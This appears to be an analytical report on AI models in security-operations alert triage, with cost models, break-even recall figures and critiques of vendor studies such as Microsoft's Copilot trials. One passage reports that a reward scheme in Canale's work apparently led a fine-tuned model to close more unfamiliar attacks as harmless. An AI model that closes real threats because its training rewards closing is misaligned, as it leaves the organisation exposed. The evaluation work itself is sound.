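Suppose, using invented numbers, that after an analyst dismisses the invoice email, the team has a 50% chance of catching the attack at each of three later points. One in eight such dismissals would then lead to a breach. If a breach cost $4 million and attacks caught earlier cost nothing, dismissing such an email would cost $500,000 on average. In practice, an attack caught late would also cost something.

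In this example, the average cost also depends on whether the first closure influences later decisions. If the benign label made analysts less suspicious and cut the chance of catching the attack at each point to 30%, about one in three dismissed emails would lead to a breach. The average cost of the same first mistake would rise to nearly $1.4 million.

It would also be wrong to charge the full cost of a breach to every alert the team dismissed. Target had at least five installations that set off FireEye alerts, plus the Symantec detection, so this method would count the same losses at least six times. The Senate staff also place some of the blame on the contractor's weak security and Target's failure to isolate its most sensitive systems.

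The average loss from a breach across many smaller companies would probably be far too low an estimate for a retailer with tens of millions of customers' card details at risk, but it would be far too high for most 3CX customers. A SOC needs to know how much harm it could still have prevented when the alert arrived, and that depends on which system was under attack and how far the attacker had got.

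### Time spent on a harmless event

A false positive starts costing money as soon as an analyst opens it. In the example of 1,000 reported emails, the assistant wrongly flags 45. At 23 minutes each, checking them takes about 17 hours, and longer if a junior analyst passes some to a senior colleague who starts the check again.

False alarms also delay the response to other alerts. If one analyst works through the 135 flagged emails in random order, each real phishing email will have an average of 22 or 23 false positives ahead of it. Checking those delays the response to a real attack by nearly nine hours of work, and an attacker who has stolen a password can use it during that time.

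When the team can't finish its queue, false positives also cause missed attacks. If the team has time for only 500 emails, the 45 false positives take the place of 45 emails that the assistant called benign. About one in 87 of those is really phishing, so checking the false positives makes the team miss roughly half an attack per 1,000 emails. This is a small loss compared with the ten attacks the assistant misses, but it would grow if the assistant flagged far more harmless emails.

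Some false positives recur. A language model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft for one SOC manager in Thurner and colleagues' study. Ten minutes of an analyst's time on that alert every night would add up to about 60 hours a year. More likely, the team would soon recognise the alert and close it at a glance or write a suppression rule.

If the team then writes a rule that ignores any large encrypted transfer at night, the tool will overlook transfers that could be data theft. A rule that names the backup server, the destination and the expected time leaves much less room for an intruder. Attackers do try to blend in with normal activity. Those at Target sent data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among the day's traffic, and disguised their program as a legitimate product from the software company BMC.

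False positives can also repeatedly affect the same people. Some participants in Thurner and colleagues' study had seen models flag emails as malicious because of broken English or foreign-language patterns. A company with many foreign suppliers might therefore keep delaying genuine messages from them, even if the assistant's overall false-positive rate looked acceptable.

### Wrongful containment

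Containment means cutting an attacker off, for instance by locking an account, blocking a web domain or disconnecting a machine from the network. When the event was harmless, these measures only disrupt the organisation's own work. The same SOC manager gave two hypothetical examples, blocking a legitimate partner's domain and isolating a critical server. The interviews include no estimate of how often such mistakes happen or how much harm they cause.

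Practitioners disagreed about whether automated actions should wait for a person's approval. One analyst considered them too risky without it. Another thought a slow response was more dangerous than a language model's mistake, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Each view makes sense for some actions. Locking one account inconveniences one person, while disconnecting the server that handles orders could stop a company's sales until someone reconnects it. It also matters who needs the account, since a doctor on a night shift may not be able to wait until morning.

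If an analyst must approve the action, a wrong malicious verdict causes this kind of damage only when the analyst accepts it. Analysts in Bono's trial accepted about half of such verdicts, though they might have been more careful if their answer could have shut down a server.

Users can't easily tell wrongful containment from correct containment. SentinelOne was right to remove the 3CX app, but customers saw a security tool break their phones. Whitelisting the app got the phones working again but also brought back malware that customers couldn't see.

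Target faced a similar choice, and its security team had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. The Senate Commerce Committee doesn't explain why, though a team might reasonably worry that the software would delete something the business needed. Automatic deletion could have removed the attackers' programs without anyone judging the alerts, but with it off, the defence depended on the team following them up.

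### Frequent false alarms and later decisions

Practitioners often say that too many false alarms teach analysts to ignore real ones, and past breaches offer some support. In *Target ignored its own warning system*, the blogger Dissent (2014) recalled that staff at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, had viewed almost 60,000 alarms set off by hackers as false positives. Galea's remark that such alerts were "not unusual" for phone apps suggests that earlier false alarms influenced 3CX's decision too. But a few well-known failures can't show how much false alarms change analysts' judgment, because the news rarely covers alarms that analysts handled correctly.

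Layman and Roden (2023) tested this directly in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. In late 2019 they recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists, to act as junior analysts. Participants judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where someone signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. They could escalate each alert, dismiss it or answer "I don't know". A short guide gave them typical travel times and other advice.

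The alerts resembled real ones from the university. In one example of a real alarm from *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), someone signed in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, through ordinary internet providers and with no sign of a VPN that could disguise the location. In a harmless example, the sign-ins came from London and Miami within an hour, but the Miami one came from a mobile phone. A traveller's phone can connect through its home country, so the person could have been in London both times.

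The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either 50% or 86% false alarms, which correspond to base rates of 50% and 14%. They excluded one person who failed an attention check.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Real attacks and harmless alerts | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Median recall (called "sensitivity" in the paper) | 83% | 86% |
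| Mean recall | 78% | 69% |
| Median time for the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant. Precision was 47 percentage points lower in the second group, which the abstract describes as "47% lower"; relative to the first group's 80%, the fall was 59%. About one escalation in five was a false alarm in the first group, and about two in three were in the second.

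Nearly all of the fall in precision from the first group to the second can be explained by the second group having fewer attacks to find, so it doesn't show that frequent false alarms made people worse at judging alerts. The published averages imply that participants wrongly escalated about 28% of harmless alerts in the first group and 23% in the second. If the first group had judged the second group's alerts with its own error rates, its precision would have been about 31%, close to the second group's 33%. The two groups made almost the same share of correct decisions.

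The result for recall is less certain. The median was slightly higher with more false alarms, but the mean was nine percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Participants in the second group saw only seven attacks each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

The extra time is also hard to interpret. People with more false alarms took 40% longer, but they had more harmless alerts to judge, and ruling out every innocent explanation may take longer than recognising an obvious attack. Layman and Roden say further analysis is needed to compare times for the two kinds of alert. They didn't tell participants how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were right, and the two groups reported similar confidence and frustration. The sessions lasted under an hour, which is too short to show how months of false alarms would affect trust.

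Older research gives better evidence on trust. People who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed it roughly that often. They checked unreliable alarms more often and responded more slowly. But when they didn't have enough information to check, they tended to follow every alarm or ignore every one. This suggests that false positives are most dangerous when the analyst can't verify them, because even a sensible analyst then has little to go on except the tool's past record.

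Frequent false alarms may also affect what people learn. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), cited by Layman and Roden, some participants trained on alerts of which 52% were attacks and others on alerts of which 12% were. All of them then judged alerts of which 32% were attacks. Those who had trained with more attacks found more of the attacks and raised fewer false alarms. A junior analyst who sees mostly false alarms might therefore be slow to learn what an attack looks like. The result also suggests that handling only the emails an assistant has flagged, a far larger share of which are real phishing, could have some training value, even if the analyst learns less about ordinary email.

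## When an assistant leaves the team better or worse off

A missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm, but false alarms are far more common. An assistant that removes hundreds of false alarms but adds a few missed attacks could leave the team better or worse off, depending on how much harm each mistake does and how many attacks the assistant misses.

### The probability at which to escalate

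Suppose an analyst believes that an alert has a probability p of being a real attack. If the analyst escalates it, there is a 1 − p chance that the event was harmless and somebody wastes time on it, at a cost of C_FP (the cost of a false positive). If the analyst closes it, there is a chance p of missing an attack, at a cost of C_FN (the cost of a false negative). Escalating is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

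(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the escalation threshold:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, the analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 50% chance of being an attack. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 9%, and at a hundred times it is 1%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so a team can use the rule without estimating the cost of either mistake in dollars.

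*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) tested the rule in a simulation with two conventional classifiers and public network data, counting a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. One classifier missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms when it escalated alerts with an attack probability above 50%. Correcting its probabilities and lowering the threshold to 9% reduced missed attacks to 77 and increased false alarms to 18,007. Attacks were very common in this data, so in a SOC where they are rare, each extra attack caught would bring many more false alarms. The paper partly credits a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability near 50%, but that rule cannot have affected the results, because the 9% threshold already escalates all of those alerts.

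The rule also works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Every small model that Canale fine-tuned produced a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, which is useless for this purpose.

Training can give a model a threshold for closing alerts that nobody chose deliberately. Canale's reward scheme gave the model 1 point for closing a harmless alert and nothing for sending it to review. The model lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned half a point for sending one to review. Compared with the right choice, a wrong closure therefore lost only 1.5 points, against 1 point for an unnecessary review, so closing earned more on average whenever the probability of attack was below 40%. Canale suggests that this may explain why the model closed more unfamiliar attacks after the training. Raising the penalty, which lowered the threshold to about 15%, reduced those closures from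 57% to 43% in one run but left them at about 70% in another, so the explanation remains unproven.

### When accepting a wrong verdict is reasonable

In the phishing trial, Bono's scoring penalized a missed phishing email four times as heavily as a false alarm, so analysts should have flagged an email only if the chance that it was phishing exceeded 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The aided analysts knew that 5% of the agent's benign verdicts were wrong. An analyst with no other evidence should therefore have accepted every benign verdict, including the wrong one.

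The analysts could also look for evidence in each email's folder. But unaided analysts, who relied on that evidence alone, called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious. If aided analysts had ignored the agent's 20 benign verdicts and judged those emails as the unaided group did, they would have gained about 3.3 points by catching the planted attack and lost about 6.7 through false alarms. They actually overruled the agent more selectively, gaining about 2.2 points and losing 2.7, so they would have scored slightly better by accepting all 20 verdicts. This result depends on the scoring, which counted a missed attack as equal to four false alarms. If it had counted as five, overruling the agent would have slightly raised their score.

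A benign verdict is enough on its own to close an alert only if the odds that it is right exceed the ratio of the harm from a missed attack to the harm from a false alarm. In the trial those odds were 19 to 1. In the ALERT-BENCH test by Tsegai and colleagues, they were about 11 to 1 for the simplest agent and 144 to 1 for AIDA, whose dismissals were right 99.3% of the time. If a missed attack is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, only AIDA's verdict would be enough. The odds also depend on the base rate and the kind of alert. AIDA missed all three alerts for service scanning, so its high average accuracy is little reason to trust a benign verdict on one of those.

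If accepting a wrong verdict can be the right decision, overreliance is harder to define. In the trial, overreliance on planted benign errors was 29 percentage points, measured against unaided analysts. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a different standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In cases where a person's own judgement differs from the AI's, the person overrelies only if they side with the AI more often than a hypothetical rational decision-maker would. That decision-maker knows how likely each side is to be right, given the case, and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.

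They then divide the payoff that a real person loses into two parts. Suppose an analyst and an assistant disagree about 20 emails, and the best policy would be to side with the assistant on 15. An analyst who sides with it on all 20 has a "reliance loss" because they follow it too often. An analyst who sides with it on 15, but the wrong 15, has a "discrimination loss", and telling them to trust the assistant less would not help. The loss in Bono's data can't be divided this way because the aided analysts didn't record their own judgement before seeing the verdict.

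The trial does show why the distinction is useful. The aided analysts beat the unaided ones but scored about two points lower than they would have by always copying the agent. Guo and colleagues describe the contradiction in such results. Doing worse than the AI alone suggests that the team followed the AI too little, but the mistakes that attract attention come from following it when it was wrong.

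Under the trial's scoring, the aided analysts lost two points by not copying the agent's verdicts. They lost about 1.5 of those points by overruling malicious verdicts, mainly because they dismissed 12% of the phishing that the agent had correctly flagged. They lost the other half point or so by overruling benign verdicts.

The 29 points still matter to a SOC, because an attacker gets in whether or not the analyst's choice was sensible. But if it was sensible, the team would do better to change the rewards or give analysts evidence that distinguishes good verdicts from bad ones than to urge them to be more careful.

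### Team recall and its break-even points

Three rates determine how many attacks a team catches when analysts see the verdicts and read every alert:

- r is the assistant's recall.
- a is the share of its correct malicious verdicts that analysts confirm.
- m is the share of the assistant's false negatives that analysts repeat.

The assistant flags a share r of the attacks, and analysts confirm a of them. It labels the remaining 1 − r benign, and analysts catch the ones where they don't repeat its mistake:

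team recall = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − m)

In the trial, analysts using the agent caught 88% of the attacks it caught (a) and missed 46% of the attacks it missed (m). With the agent's recall at 80%, team recall is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54, or about 81%. Unaided analysts caught 82% of the first group of attacks and 83% of the second, which is about one point better than the team overall.

A correct malicious verdict raised the chance of catching an attack by 6 percentage points, while a wrong benign verdict lowered it by 29. If r is the assistant's recall, the gains and losses balance when r × 6 = (1 − r) × 29, which gives r = 29 ÷ 35, or about 83%. Showing verdicts therefore raises team recall only if the assistant's recall is above that level.

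With auto-closing, m is 100% because no analyst is there to disagree. Team recall falls to r × a, and the assistant needs recall of about 93% for the team to match unaided analysts.

Both break-even points depend on the 6-point gain, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 19. If there was no gain, even a perfect assistant would only match unaided analysts. If the gain was 12 points, the break-even points would fall to about 71% for shown verdicts and 87% for auto-closing. The paper also gives overall unaided recall as 79% rather than 82%, without explaining the difference. With the lower figure, the break-even points would be about 74% and 90%.

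| Assistant | Its own recall | Team recall, verdicts shown | Team recall, auto-closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest ALERT-BENCH agent | 59.6% | 74% | 52% |
| Bono's realistic scenario | 80% | 81% | 70% |
| AIDA | 96.9% | 87% | 85% |

The first and last rows assume that analysts would treat ALERT-BENCH alerts as Bono's analysts treated emails, which nobody has tested. The rates might also change with the assistant. Analysts who know that 99% of benign verdicts are right will probably question fewer of them, so m should rise as the assistant improves. The damage would be limited because a better assistant leaves fewer attacks for analysts to miss.

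Many teams don't know their assistant's recall. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises a survey by the vendor Prophet Security in which 30% of AI users said the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's conclusion at least 90% of the time. Since most alerts are harmless, an assistant could reach that level of agreement with either excellent or very poor recall.

### A thousand reported emails

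Recall measures only the share of attacks caught. To account for false alarms and time as well, we can use a new batch of 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are phishing, close to the share in Bono's sample. The agent has 80% precision and 80% recall, so it flags 120 emails, of which 96 are phishing and 24 are harmless. It calls the other 880 benign, including 24 that are phishing.

The trial's rates then give the expected results for three ways of working. When analysts see the verdicts, for example, they miss 12% of the 96 flagged attacks and 46% of the 24 unflagged ones, about 23 in total. The last column assumes that an analyst's time costs $60 an hour and that each false escalation wastes 30 minutes.

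| Way of working | Attacks missed | False escalations | Minutes spent on triage | Cost, excluding missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 21 | 311 | 2,340 | $11,670 |
| Verdicts shown on the whole queue | 23 | 133 | 1,920 | $5,900 |
| Auto-closing | 36 | 13 | 312 | $700 |

Auto-closing saves about $5,200 compared with showing verdicts but misses 13 more attacks, so it is cheaper unless an extra missed attack costs more than about $400 on average. It saves nearly $11,000 compared with unaided work but misses 14 more attacks, so the break-even cost is about $775 per extra missed attack. A team that can choose among all three needs only the $400 figure, because above it showing verdicts is better than auto-closing.

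Showing verdicts is also better than unaided work if a missed attack costs less than about $4,800. This figure is fragile because it depends on analysts missing just over one more attack with verdicts than without them. If the agent's correct malicious verdicts didn't actually help analysts, the difference would be seven attacks and the break-even cost would be about $830.

An average cost of $400 per missed phishing email is far below the cost of a breach because most phishing emails never lead to one. If a breach cost $4 million and other missed emails cost nothing, that average would mean one breach for every 10,000 missed emails. A team that expects breaches more often than that should not rely on the trial's figures to close these emails automatically.

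### Other costs and error rates

The break-even costs change a good deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Auto-closing beats unaided work if an extra miss costs less than | Auto-closing beats shown verdicts if an extra miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $775 | $400 |
| A false escalation takes 10 minutes | $355 | $215 |
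| A false escalation takes 75 minutes | $1,720 | $820 |
| Each email takes ten times as long to triage | $2,060 | $1,520 |
| Analysts wrongly escalate half as many emails that the agent correctly called benign | $460 | $265 |
| The agent's recall is 60% | $315 | $205 |
| The agent's recall is 90% | $3,130 | $795 |
| Only 2% of emails are phishing | $5,190 | $2,650 |
| Correct malicious verdicts don't help analysts | $550 | $400 |

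The 75 minutes is the average length of a thorough investigation in Kohgadai's survey, where the median was about 45. In the row for 2% phishing, the agent flags the same share of harmless emails as before, so its precision drops to about 37%. Doubling an analyst's hourly cost would double every figure in the table.

False escalations make up about 80% of the cost of unaided work, so the case for auto-closing depends heavily on how often people raise false alarms. The trial probably overstates that rate, because its analysts came from outside the organisation, had no sign-in logs, and had to choose between two answers. In-house analysts who recognise the company's newsletters and suppliers should raise fewer false alarms, which would weaken the case. The rarity of phishing strengthens it, because analysts have to read much more to find each attack that the agent missed.

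These calculations leave out speed. Canale simulated the trade-off in a run with 73 attacks. When people reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the system acted on the model's confident verdicts and closed alerts it judged benign, it contained 17 in a median of 8.9 minutes. Human reviews fell from 76 a day to six, but two of the system's 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident.

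Automation missed 15 attacks but contained the other 17 about 20 minutes sooner. For that to reduce the total damage, containing an attack 20 minutes sooner would have to prevent, on average, almost 90% as much damage as containing it at all. That might be true of malware that spreads in minutes, but it is unlikely for most phishing. The simulated reviewers were slow but apparently never wrong, which makes human review look better than it would be in practice.

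### Alerts that nobody reads

The comparison so far has assumed that unaided analysts read the whole queue, but supporters of auto-closing can fairly object that many teams don't. An analyst with 82% recall who reads a random 60% of the queue catches 49% of the attacks (0.82 × 0.6), while auto-closing with the 80% agent catches 70%. On this view, many of the attacks the agent misses would have gone unread anyway.

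The 60% matches Prophet Security's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, which describes a 2025 survey of nearly 300 security leaders and practitioners in which about 40% of alerts went uninvestigated. Other surveys give a wide range. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports 42%, based on a survey that Microsoft commissioned from the research firm Omdia. According to CIO Dive, a Ponemon Institute survey for Crogl, a company that sells AI agents, found that organisations investigated 37% of their alerts. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that 63% of alerts remained unaddressed in a survey of 1,450 people by Vectra AI (2026), which sells attack-detection tools.

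| Survey | Commissioned by | Respondents | Alerts unread | Attacks caught if analysts read the rest at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai | Prophet Security | 250 | 28% | 59% |
| Prophet Security | Prophet Security | Nearly 300 | 40% | 49% |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | 300 | 42% | 48% |
| CIO Dive | Crogl | 649 | 63% | 30% |
| Techzine | Vectra AI | 1,450 | 63% | 30% |

All of these companies sell products marketed as helping with alert overload, and the figures are respondents' estimates rather than counts from their systems. "Unaddressed" may also include alerts that teams deliberately set aside. Such figures can reappear in research papers without their origin being obvious. Bono and colleagues (2024) report that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved, citing a 2023 report by Vectra AI. Many teams very likely do leave a substantial share of alerts unread, but the exact share is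 uncertain.

The calculation also assumes that analysts choose alerts at random. In practice, they usually start with the alerts their tools rate as most severe, which should contain more of the attacks. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* offers some evidence from another vendor. Across 25 million alerts, only about 1% of real threats were in low-severity alerts, which teams often ignore by design.

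The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) uses the same data to warn of 54 missed threats a year at an average organisation, which it describes as 1% of 450,000 alerts. But 1% of 450,000 is 4,500, and 54 makes sense only as 1% of about 5,400 real threats.

If Intezer's figure is right, it considerably weakens the case for auto-closing. A team that skipped only low-severity alerts would still read 99% of the attacks and, with 82% recall, catch about 81% of them, which is better than auto-closing with an 80% agent. Unread alerts strengthen the case for auto-closing only if the alerts analysts do read contain less than about 86% of the attacks.

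Unread alerts contain some attacks. In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved serious, and 34% said this had happened at least three times in a year. But the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day and left 22% uninvestigated, or about 8,000 a year. Three serious alerts among those would be about one in 2,700. Severity ratings may be less useful for reported emails, because a convincing fake invoice and a real one can look equally routine. For those emails, it may be fairer to assume that analysts choose which ones to read at random.

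Even with random reading, the argument supports using an assistant more clearly than it supports auto-closing alerts without reading them. A team that can read 60% of the 1,000 emails unaided has about 1,400 minutes. If it reads the agent's 120 flagged emails first, it has time left for about two-thirds of the emails the agent judged benign. At the trial's rates, it would catch 78% of the attacks, compared with 70% under auto-closing and 49% unaided.

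The last eight points take far more analyst time, though. Reading the flagged emails takes less than four minutes per attack caught, while reading those marked benign takes about two hours per attack, or nearly seven with false escalations included. If seven hours spent on the team's other unread alerts would usually find an attack of similar importance, its analysts should read those alerts first.

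## What vendors' productivity studies measure and leave out

To judge whether an assistant is worth having, a team needs to know how much time it saves and how many mistakes it adds. Vendors have mostly published figures on time. Bono's phishing trial is the only vendor study covered here that reports how often analysts accepted a wrong verdict. Some of the others use measures that would improve if analysts closed real attacks as harmless.

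### Microsoft's first trial

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's first randomised trial of the product, now called Security Copilot, which ran between October 2023 and January 2024. The trial tested 149 novices with basic IT skills, then 147 professionals who worked for large companies through a staffing agency. A random half of each group had Copilot. The product has changed a great deal since the trial, but Microsoft was still using the results in its marketing in 2025.

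The test environment contained two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one in which the attacker took over a mailbox to commit fraud. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response. They also wrote a summary, which a language model checked for 15 key facts. The table gives average scores without and with Copilot.

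| Task (maximum score) | Professionals' score | Professionals' time with Copilot | Novices' score | Novices' time with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts (5) | 3.54 → 3.97 | 10% less (not significant) | 2.87 → 3.84 | 22% less |
| Incident facts (5) | 3.15 → 3.13 | 21% less | 2.88 → 3.59 | 17% less |
| Response (5) | 2.95 → 2.97 | 26% more | 2.70 → 3.87 | 19% less (not significant) |
| All questions (15) | 9.07 → 9.74 | 23% less | 7.15 → 9.67 | 26% less |
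| Key facts in summary (15) | 4.67 → 6.95 | 46% less | 5.89 → 10.61 | 29% less (weakly significant) |

The professionals' overall score rose by 7%, from about 60% to 65% of the available points, and nearly all of the improvement came from the questions about scripts. The three task scores add up to a gain of only about 4%, perhaps because some people didn't complete every task. Novices' scores rose by 35%.

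The times in the table are adjusted for equal accuracy. Edelman and colleagues estimated how much longer the more accurate people in the unaided group took, and used this to predict how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot users' scores. This assumes that the less accurate people would have improved by spending more time, which they may not have. The adjustment hardly matters for professionals, because those using Copilot were 22% faster even before it was applied. It matters more for novices, many of whom gave up or guessed when they had no help.

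Professionals with Copilot took 26% longer on the response questions and did no better. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to Copilot often taking more than 20 seconds to open, a large delay on what was by far the shortest task. That explanation is plausible, and a newer version may well be faster. But Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, a one-page summary of the trial, lists the three tasks on which professionals were faster with Copilot and leaves out this one.

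Participants never had to decide whether an incident was an attack, so the trial couldn't have detected an analyst wrongly closing an incident because Copilot called it harmless. It could have detected some other errors, such as Copilot misreading a script, because Copilot's users would then probably have chosen more wrong answers. The higher scores are therefore evidence that Copilot helped people understand an attack they already knew about.

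The summaries are weaker evidence, because Edelman and colleagues did not ask the grading model to look for ungrounded claims. A summary with seven true facts and three invented ones would have received the same content score as one with only the seven true facts. Participants could also paste in Copilot's summary, so the score partly measures Copilot's writing. Even with its help, professionals left out about eight of the 15 facts. Novices included more, both with and without Copilot. Unless the grading changed between the two rounds, this suggests the score depended more on length than on expertise.

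*Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts* (Cambon, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) reported 44% more correct answers and 151% more key facts for novices. Edelman and colleagues later revised the data cleaning and the grader's questions, which lowered the figures to 35% and 80%. Edelman's slide deck *Selected Copilot Experiments* (2024) still used the old figures four months later.

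Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the unaided group took only five minutes longer. The novices may have been estimating the time they would have needed to do equally well alone, which is a reasonable reading of the question. In a separate trial of office tasks, Edelman reports that Copilot users estimated a saving of 36 minutes when the measured saving was 12. A SOC that asks its analysts how much time an assistant saves could therefore get a figure several times too high.

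Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks closely matched to Copilot's abilities, and that real work also involves "figuring out what needs figuring out". They also note that the professionals had to work without their usual tools. Cambon and colleagues disclose their conflict of interest as Microsoft researchers studying Microsoft products.

The same report describes an experiment that, unlike the security trial, included a question chosen to make the AI tool answer wrongly. Participants researched questions with either ordinary search or the tool, which was built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The two groups were about equally accurate when the tool was right, but its users' accuracy fell below 50% on the question chosen to make it wrong.

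### Resolution time in working SOCs

A laboratory trial can't show whether an assistant saves time in ordinary work. For their 2024 study, Bono and colleagues used records from customers' SOCs. They matched 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't, and compared how resolution times changed in the two groups. The data covered 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024.

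Compared with the other group, adopters were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, but either difference could easily be due to chance. From the third month they were 30% faster, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Given the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 51%.

Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations needed time to learn the tool. But the data cover only six months, so organisations that adopted late contribute nothing to the third-month figure, and early adopters may have differed from them in other ways. A stricter analysis, which compared each large organisation with itself over time, found a similar reduction of 34% (p = 0.039). Most other checks gave reductions of around 30%, with p-values close to 0.05. When Bono and colleagues stopped excluding the shortest incidents, the reduction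 fell to 23% and was no longer significant (p = 0.16).

The paper acknowledges two limits of its comparison. An organisation whose security budget has grown might spend the money on both Copilot and more analysts, so the extra staff could explain some of the time saved. The organisations that expect to benefit most from Copilot are also the most likely to buy it, so others might save less time.

Mean time to resolution falls when analysts wrongly close attacks. It measures the average time from when an analyst opens an incident until somebody marks it resolved, including as a false positive. Suppose an analyst handles nine harmless incidents in 20 minutes each and takes 200 minutes to resolve one real attack. The average is 38 minutes. If the analyst instead dismisses the attack after 20 minutes, the average falls to 20 minutes, an apparent improvement of 47%.

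The study analysed the logarithm of the time spent on each incident, which gives long incidents less weight. If one incident in ten were an attack that took ten times as long as the others, wrongly closing every attack as quickly as the other incidents would look like an improvement of about 21%. The study found a 30% reduction, so wrong closures are unlikely to explain the whole result. Less careful checking of all incidents could explain it, though, and the data can't distinguish that from more efficient work.

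The study also left out every incident that took more than 12 hours to resolve, because factors unrelated to Copilot, such as shift changes and new priorities, can prolong them. It therefore excludes an attack that a team investigates properly for three days, but would count the same attack as a quick resolution if an analyst closed it in ten minutes. Raising the limit to two days, which still excludes the three-day investigation, gave a similar reduction of 32% (p = 0.064), so the cut-off doesn't seem to create the result.

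Microsoft's *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, a 2025 marketing e-book, presents the 30% as a "sustained improvement" that minimises attackers' dwell time. The study gives only one estimate for the third month onwards, so it can't show that the improvement lasted. It also didn't measure dwell time, which keeps increasing if an analyst wrongly closes the incident.

### Reopened incidents

Faster work would be less worrying if the same SOCs had also become more accurate. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) uses reopened incidents as a proxy for accuracy, on the reasoning that an analyst's decision to resolve an incident was wrong if somebody reopens it when new information arrives. The study compared 378 organisations that had adopted Copilot with similar ones that hadn't, using data from August 2024 to February 2025. From the third month, adopters'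 incidents were 68% less likely to be reopened.

Before calculating this, Bono and colleagues removed incidents with more than 1,000 alerts and organisations that had reopened over 80% of their incidents. Together these made up about 12% of the data. They then tested other choices:

| Analysis | Fall in the chance of reopening | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding organisations that reopened over 80% | 68% | 0.006 |
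| Without that exclusion | 19% | 0.137 |
| Excluding organisations that reopened over 60% | 70% | 0.133 |
| Adjusting for the security products involved | 72% | 0.137 |
| Adjusting for the type of alert | 74% | 0.126 |

The 80% filter is defensible. A SOC that reopens four incidents in five probably does so because of its software or procedures, since it could hardly be wrong that often. But then reopening isn't always a sign of a mistake. Bono and colleagues are somewhat reassured that every analysis points in the same direction, and three of the four alternatives give an effect about as large as the original. None of the four effects is statistically significant, however, so the evidence that reopening fell at all is fairly weak.

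A fall in reopening also doesn't have to mean fewer mistakes. Leaving aside incidents that teams reopen for other reasons, the rate has two parts:

reopening rate = share of incidents wrongly closed × chance that someone notices the mistake

Suppose a team closes 1,000 incidents, 20 of them wrongly, and later notices half of those mistakes, so it reopens ten. With an assistant, the team wrongly closes 30 of 1,000 but notices only a tenth of the mistakes, so it reopens three. The reopening rate has fallen by 70% while wrong closures have risen by half.

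Assistants could plausibly make mistakes harder to notice, though nobody has shown this. A colleague may see less reason to recheck a closed incident with a fluent explanation attached than one with a two-word note. If nobody questions a mistake, the incident stays closed and the reopening rate doesn't count it.

Bono and colleagues also found 23% fewer alerts per incident from the third month, which they interpret as analysts stopping attacks earlier. If an analyst wrongly closes an incident and the next alert from the same attack starts a new one, the first incident will also contain fewer alerts. In their four alternative analyses, the reduction ranged from 13% to 30% and was never statistically significant.

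The study also looked at alerts about possible leaks of sensitive data, such as an employee copying a confidential file to a USB drive. Across 71 organisations, Copilot adoption was associated with an 18% fall in the time to classify an alert, but only for alerts that analysts marked as true positives in the web portal. The study found no significant saving on false positives, which is disappointing for SOCs where most alerts are harmless. Analysts assigned these labels themselves, so if they dismissed a real leak, the study counted it as a false positive.

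In its e-book, Microsoft puts the 68% figure under the heading "Increase resolution accuracy" and says teams are "getting it right the first time". It leaves out the 19% figure and the study's warning that its data can't isolate Copilot's effect.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested an assistant from Dropzone AI, which sells automated alert investigation. Dropzone is a member of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. CSA says in its announcement (2025) that Dropzone supported the project but had no influence on its content, and that CSA's own researchers analysed the data.

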